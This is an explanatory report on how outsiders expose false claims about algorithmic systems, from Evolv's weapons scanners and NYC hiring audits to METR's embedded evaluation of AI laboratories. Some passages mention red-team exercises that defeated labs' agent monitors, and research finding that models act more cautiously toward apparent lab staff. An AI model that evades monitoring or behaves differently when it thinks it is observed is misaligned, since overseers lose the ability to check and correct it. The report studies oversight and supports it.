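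How quickly each discrepancy came to light depended mostly on who held the evidence. Maverick's lower rank appeared within two weeks because anyone could use the released model. The Swedish agency and the Australian departments held the evidence against themselves, and those discrepancies took about six years to expose. Epic's model is an exception. Hospitals had the scores and diagnoses all along, but somebody had to think the company's figure was worth checking.

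In several cases the outsiders got the crucial records from someone other than the developer, such as the Florida sheriff who had the COMPAS scores or the Swedish agency's supervisor. Chance also played a part in Utah, where the state's auditor examined Banjo only after news broke about its founder's past, which was unrelated to the software.

Developers mostly responded to measurements alone with a clarification or a new version. The Swedish agency kept its model for months after journalists published their figures, and dropped it once a regulator had opened an inquiry. Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. Journalists' and campaigners' audits had led to lawsuits, regulatory action and moratoriums, while the effects of academic and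 consultants' audits were often unclear. Publicity may explain some of this difference, since newspapers report lawsuits that follow their own stories, while consultants' work for clients is usually confidential.

### What each route can and cannot detect

| Route | What it can show to be false | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical reconstruction | A published formula | The real formula, and inputs missing from the data |
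| Freedom-of-information requests | An account that conflicts with the agency's own records | Anything the agency withheld or never wrote down |
| Compelled evidence | A claim about what people knew | Facts that nobody recorded or measured |
| Customers' outcome data | An accuracy figure, for that customer | Accuracy elsewhere |
| Traffic analysis | A claim that data stays in the browser or goes only to named recipients | Storage, training and transfers between servers |
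| Repeated benchmark runs | A score presented as the released model's | A false score for a version that outsiders can't use |
| Negotiated access | A summary that misstates its evidence, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from it | Whatever the developer holds back |

Reconstruction, outcome data, traffic analysis and benchmark runs all test what a system does. They work best against a statement that contains a number or the word "never," but they reveal almost nothing about what the developer knew. For example, Epic's 0.76 and Michigan's 0.63 could both be honest measurements. Documents can show what people knew, but they reveal little about what the system does. The Robodebt emails helped establish who had held back the legal advice, but finding out how many debts were wrong required recalculating them.

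Performance tests usually don't expose statements that are accurate but misleading. If LMArena had rerun Maverick's experimental version, the score would probably have been close to 1417 again. DWP's sentence about "immediate concerns" correctly reported the department's view. An outsider challenging such a statement has to find the fact it omits, which is easier with access to the evidence behind it. METR found the survey miscount through such access and could not have found it by testing Opus 4.6.

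Some statements cannot be disproved by any of these methods. Because the Swedish agency had never investigated parents' intent, outsiders could show only that its estimate of deliberate fraud had no good basis. DWP's stated lack of concern about race was similarly hard to disprove because the department had not measured race. When a developer avoids measuring something, its claims about it are harder to disprove, although critics can still object that the claims are unsupported.

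Two sources of evidence can reveal more together than either does alone. Rudin and colleagues' graph might have reflected gaps in their data, but Northpointe's reply made that much less likely. DeepSeek had told a regulator that one recipient no longer received prompts, but traffic analysis showed its website sending conversation titles to that recipient.

### An audit of one hiring test

Developers also pay for checks on their own systems and publicise the results. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance.

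HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates. After critics said that its algorithms were biased, it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to audit them. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." But The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that ORCAA looked only at a hiring test for people early in their careers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and fairness experts, but did not examine the code or the training data.

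HireVue replied that it had made the audit report public and that its press release specified the scenario. It also said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use, that this use overlapped substantially with most candidates' assessments, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. HireVue's reply answers the charge of concealment well, but interviews can identify people's concerns about a test without showing whether its predictions are biased, and few readers of "work as advertised" would guess that the auditors had not examined the algorithm. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she could not comment, so the public had only HireVue's account of who chose the narrow scope.

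Audits paid for by developers can still be critical. Who sets the criteria and who controls the text probably matter more than who pays. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report, in 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal." Facebook then said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. Pymetrics also paid the Northeastern team that examined it, but the team kept the right to publish.

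A regulator's involvement may not help expose discrepancies if the company is judged against its own goals. According to the German Marshall Fund, the outside privacy assessments that the FTC often requires in settlements use this standard. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings over its services.

### Evolv's "fully independent" test

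Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through weapons scanners called Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Evolv advertised that visitors would not have to empty their pockets, and its chief executive said the system had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives."

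In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Its public March 2022 report gave Express a score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv presented the result as "third party validation" by a "trusted, fully independent third party."

NCS4 had also written a longer private report. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the university mistakenly released it to IPVM, a security-technology research firm, in response to a public-records request. The university refused NBC Chicago's request for the same report. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that Express missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs and scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting them. Express found most guns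 but missed some very small ones.

With only 24 walkthroughs, the true miss rate for those knives could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 61%, but even one miss is enough to disprove the claim of "all." The overall score was high because it averaged many features, and IPVM says the criteria gave far more weight to things like working LED lights than to finding weapons. A product that scores a perfect 3 on nineteen criteria and 1.3 on the twentieth still averages 2.9.

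IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, including a draft agreement that named Evolv as the test's sponsor. Two sources estimated the price at about $20,000. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria, and the report went through at least 14 drafts. BBC News found that in one draft, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" and a reference to the score of 1.3.

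Evolv replied that publishing the system's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint, and that prospective customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement. This is a reasonable argument for withholding which knives got through, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the scanner recognises every weapon. Evolv also said it had never asked for changes to the scores. But IPVM had obtained an email from the day before publication in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete one of them. NCS4 did not delete it.

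NCS4 defended its process, saying that it had treated Evolv's tracked changes only as feedback, that it controlled the original document, and that its evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities." This weakens Evolv's position, because Evolv had presented the report as such a validation.

### Evolv's scanners in use

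In October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed another student with it. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. The scanners have also found weapons, including five knives in Rockford, Illinois, where they repeatedly gave alerts for harmless items such as laptops, NBC Chicago reports. KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) describes a Texas student who faced charges in November 2026 after an Evolv system detected a gun.

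Such incidents can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. New York's 2024 subway trial has the same problem. Police released the results two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024). In 2,749 scans at 20 stations, Express gave 118 false alerts and found 12 knives and no guns. About one alert in eleven was correct, or fewer if some of the knives were legal. Police wouldn't say whether any were, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

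The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure," and it may have been a poor use of police time, but finding no guns is almost no evidence against the scanner. If one passenger in 10,000 carries a gun, a perfect scanner would find none in 2,749 scans about three times out of four. The trial's 4.3% false alert rate was also far below the school's 50%, so the rate depends on which setting a buyer uses and what people are carrying.

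### The FTC's case and what it changed

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv and settled the case on the same day. Ferguson (2024) summarises the two counts in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. The FTC alleged that Evolv's claims about Express were false or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that Evolv had promoted NCS4's test as independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at NCS4 conferences.

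The order, reproduced in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms or testing. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty. NBC Chicago's headline that the FTC "finds" Evolv made false claims is too strong, because the complaint was settled without a court testing its allegations.

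In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv said that it disagreed with the allegations, that the case concerned past marketing language, and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The order does let Evolv keep selling Express. But the FTC had alleged, in Ferguson's summary, that Express failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, which is hard to describe as a complaint about marketing language alone.

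The order gave some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 the right to cancel. Holyoak supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no authority to rewrite contracts (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson thought the cancellation right was at the very edge of the agency's power.

The right to cancel covered about 4% of Evolv's scanners. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had already seen how Express worked. A pilot would quickly show a school how often the scanner stops students with laptops, but not how many knives it misses, unless the school tested it with knives. Evolv later added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform*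 (2026).

### New York's compulsory audits

HireVue and Evolv commissioned their checks voluntarily, but since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its tool has a low one.

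For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The low number of audits doesn't prove that most of these companies broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance." Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city.

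The audits did reveal some unfavourable results, since 53% of them reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratio considerably. Suppose an audit finds that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex. If all 40 were women, the ratio depends on how many of them advanced:

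| Of the 40 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None advanced | 45 of 140 = 32% | 0.64 |
| All advanced | 85 of 140 = 61% | 1.21 |

When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Both percentages show how many of the ratios could breach the four-fifths rule, not how many tools are biased.

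Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows invented test data when there is too little real data, and one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other employers. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, so applicants could not tell how much of the data came from the company they were applying to. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases," but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

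Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code. The researchers studied the audits, not hiring itself, so they can't tell whether the law has made hiring fairer. Their findings do show that a law requiring audits can still produce few of them, many of poor quality. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require the enforcement agency to run a public archive of audits, partly because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

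### Why the cases give no rate of misdescription

A dozen discrepancies might suggest that developers often misdescribe their systems, but the number of known cases depends on three things:

$$\text{known cases}=\text{descriptions}\times\text{share that are wrong}\times\text{chance of exposure}$$

Here are two invented industries:

| | Industry A | Industry B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
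| Wrong descriptions | 50 | 500 |
| Chance that outsiders expose a wrong one | 50% | 5% |
| Known cases | 25 | 25 |

Two industries could each have 25 known cases even if companies in one misdescribe their systems ten times as often as companies in the other. For real developers, nobody knows what share of descriptions are wrong or how likely a wrong one is to be exposed. Even the number of descriptions is unclear, since a brochure could count as one description or as fifty.

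The chance of exposure also varies between developers, so the cases can't be used to rank them. Public bodies have to answer freedom-of-information requests, while companies usually don't, and laboratories that disclose more open themselves to more criticism. False claims about what happens on a company's servers are probably underrepresented because outsiders can seldom test them. Accurate descriptions are missing because a hospital that confirms a vendor's figure has little new to report.

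Published audits that companies pay for may make the industry look better than it is, because companies that expect bad results may never commission one. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turn her down because their lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they can't fix.

Outsiders' findings can be wrong too. ProPublica's regression handled age badly, Michigan's researchers understated how many overlooked patients Epic's model flagged, and IMDEA's researchers reported that a problem affected four chatbots when it affected two. IPVM dates the Evolv test to 2022 in one place, a year late, and gives a knife detection rate of 53%, whereas NBC Chicago gives 58%. Most of the errors that affected a conclusion made the developer look worse, perhaps because outsiders check a striking result less carefully when it fits their suspicions. But these too are only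 the errors that somebody caught, often because the outsiders had published their data or methods.

To estimate how often discrepancies occur, researchers would have to choose a set of claims before knowing which were doubtful, test all of them and publish every result. Epoch AI came close when it checked eight developers' scores on one science benchmark. It found no discrepancies, but even if those eight were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. In Jazlan and colleagues' study, the privacy policies of three out of 20 chatbots left out Microsoft Clarity. That is a rate of 15%, but only for one kind of omission among the chatbots they chose to test.

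## The terms on which outsiders can check AI laboratories

To test a preselected set of laboratories' safety claims, researchers would need access to internal models, records and staff. As of December 2026, American law gives outside evaluators no right to any of these, so they get only the access each laboratory agrees to. The European Union's regulator can demand more.

### Agreements with evaluators and government institutes

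METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it free access to their models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

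For its pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR obtained better terms than before. No company could block the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. All four stayed, but if a company with bad results had left, readers would have seen a report on the other three and might have taken it as typical of the industry.

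Government institutes also rely on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AISI tests models by arrangement with the companies, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. These arrangements don't guarantee full information. AISI, for example, had to assess the newer Claude models without details of their training.

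### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

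Under the proposal, evaluators may publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic may redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving a right to redact in the first proposal meant "you've already lost the game in terms of safety." Chiodo's judgement seems too strong, since some details of a laboratory's security would help attackers. The exception for proprietary information is more worrying because it could cover almost anything about how a laboratory builds its models.

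Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic did have that power over METR's spring review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

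METR takes no money from laboratories, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it could lose some of that work if a finding frightened those businesses.

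The redactions have caused a dispute with British MPs. After METR published its November assessment of research at Anthropic, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, asked the company to explain what it had removed. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), repeated the company's earlier reason on 4 December and declined to give the committee the missing information. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White did not mention showing the committee the information in private, as DWP had done with the Independent Monitoring Authority.

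### What the law requires

The main laws and proposals differ in whether anyone outside the laboratory has to check its claims:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who outside must check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | Independent evaluators must test the model, with exceptions |
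| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | Outside auditors or evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in the US House | Evaluators inside the laboratory |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest requirements, including publishing and following a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a danger.

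SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which might protect an honest mistake such as Anthropic's July count of its incidents.

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but doesn't require it to use any. The attorney general would therefore usually learn that a statement was false only from an employee, an incident or a voluntary evaluator. The law does preserve some evidence, because a developer that redacts a published document must keep the original text for five years. The developer must also describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can.

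New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could become a real outside check on laboratories, but the law does not require them to hire auditors.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar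 to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.

The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations are qualified. The code also requires outsiders to test the model, but not to check whether the company's whole safety argument is sound. The AI Office can do that itself, because since August 2026 it has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The public may see only a summary of what the companies send the Office.

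### Proposals for a stronger check

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the leading laboratories to include outside evaluators in their development process, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Anthropic's Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed similar legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic can end its present arrangement whenever it likes, which is one weakness that a legal requirement would fix.

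Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, and it has power over them because the law requires most brokers to join. Without a similar legal requirement, an AI body could test a dangerous model but could not stop a company from releasing it or leaving the body.

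Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they have a reason to exaggerate problems. No laboratory wants to show competitors its unreleased work, either.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House prefers the industry to police itself. In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI announced a plan to report incidents publicly. The plan fits this approach because it is voluntary and brings in third-party auditors only for complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, welcomed such steps but told Curi that they were "only based on their goodwill."

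### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The comparison with bank supervisors particularly annoys Gyges, because supervisors work for the government and have legal powers over the bank, while METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away.

Gyges's most serious objection is about personal relationships. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and wants an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts of interest publicly.

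Curi gives two more examples of how closely AI laboratories and the people who check them are connected. A lead investigator of the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People who have worked at a laboratory also know where to look for problems, so METR would lose expertise if it had a rule against hiring them.

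Moving evaluators into the laboratory could make the social problem worse. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Chiodo worries that auditors who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticise them. But he says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Evaluators therefore can't avoid this risk by keeping their distance, but a laboratory could reduce it by rotating them or by having fellow evaluators who never visit review their conclusions.

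Gyges points out that METR accepts free use of models from laboratories, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, back to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. The argument about money is weaker than the one about friendships, because METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026 and so probably doesn't depend on that one grant, and because Gyges gives no example of a donor influencing a finding.

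Then there is METR's size. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges thinks METR could not even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it. But a small team doesn't have to watch everything if it can choose a random sample. Suppose a laboratory says that a person approves every risky action by its agents, and in fact nobody approved 5% of them. The chance that an evaluator who checks 60 random actions finds at least one violation is:

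$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$$

The result is the same whether the laboratory's agents took 10,000 risky actions or 10 million. But if only one action in 10,000 lacked approval, the same sample would find a violation less than 1% of the time. Six people can therefore catch widespread failures, but they could easily miss a single disastrous run like the one Anthropic overlooked in July. They also have to draw the sample themselves, from complete records.

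METR's published criticism of Anthropic's staff survey and August risk report is the best evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The right to disclose redactions, which METR had for its November review, also helps to answer that charge.

Still, METR's account of its four-company pilot partly supports Gyges. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend is ordinary care, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, since customers and legislators might reasonably want to know which laboratory has the weakest safeguards.

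METR's work is still useful, although Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator and that Anthropic can end its access. Evaluators with imperfect access have already found errors that nobody could have found from outside, and a company that suddenly expelled them would have to explain why. This works as long as the company doesn't lie to its evaluators or hide important records. In the Robodebt case, officials did both, and the watchdog went badly wrong. A laboratory will also be under more pressure to conceal a problem when the risk is serious and an honest answer could delay a valuable model.

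Employee-like access may also create a technical problem. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to give more cautious answers to people who seem to work at AI laboratories. The average effect was small, but an evaluator using an employee's account may get more cautious answers than other users would. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the visible reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

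### Claims too vague to check

Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access would need a definite claim to check. Cotra thinks that laboratories' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for this, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results.

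Three invented claims illustrate the problem:

| Claim | What would disprove it |
| --- | --- |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | Almost nothing, short of a catastrophe |
| We monitor our agents carefully | Evidence of very poor monitoring, if people agree on what "carefully" means |
| Software checks 99% of our agents' sessions within an hour | A random sample of session logs |

An evaluator with the same access as an employee could check whether the third claim is true in an afternoon. To check the first, the evaluator has to judge how dangerous the models are, a scientific question on which experts disagree. But the third claim is less informative than it looks, because software can check every session and still miss most of the misbehaviour. A laboratory could make many precise, true statements of this kind without showing that its models are safe.

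SB 53 may encourage vagueness. A figure is easier to prove false than a statement that the company takes a risk seriously, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer statement.

Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence instead of mainly checking what companies have claimed. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as possible. Competitors could then learn which safety methods work, details that laboratories find legally and socially difficult to share privately. Scientists outside the industry could also help set safety standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain than laboratory staff from moving fast.

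Cotra's proposal depends on access at least as much as auditing does, so it concerns what evaluators should do once they have access. It also conflicts with redactions more directly than auditing does. A company can let an auditor publish a verdict while keeping the data secret, but the kind of investigation she describes loses much of its value if outsiders can't see the data. She accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

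The objection applies less to the smaller claims that support a laboratory's conclusion. "None of the participants" and "three incidents" were precise enough for someone to find them wrong. Finding such errors helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of an argument, though it doesn't establish how large the overall risk is.

### Whether laboratories act on what outsiders find

Even a precise, well-supported finding may change nothing. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. The researchers identified 1,120 findings about leading models and classed 211 as adverse results that might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. They then looked for public evidence that anyone had responded:

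| Type of response | Findings considered | With a documented response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific, proportionate action by the company | 179 that met the criteria for significant risk | 25 (14%) |
| Any use in public policy | 211 | 40 (19%) |
| Binding policy action | 211 | 1 |

Companies may also have acted on some of the other 86% of significant findings. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the evaluation. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or that had already planned the fix and so didn't credit the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies may also fix problems before an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did with several of METR's objections to its first risk report, and those problems may never appear among the published findings.

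The true share of findings that led to a change is therefore probably higher than 14%, but outsiders can't tell how much higher. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by retesting for the problem after a few months. The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings, fix problems and have the fixes verified.

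Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar argument to Rubio-Licht, saying that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," including a duty to fix deficiencies and a way to report failed safety checks to people outside the company. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's voluntary arrangement requires a laboratory to delay or change a model because an outside evaluator objects.
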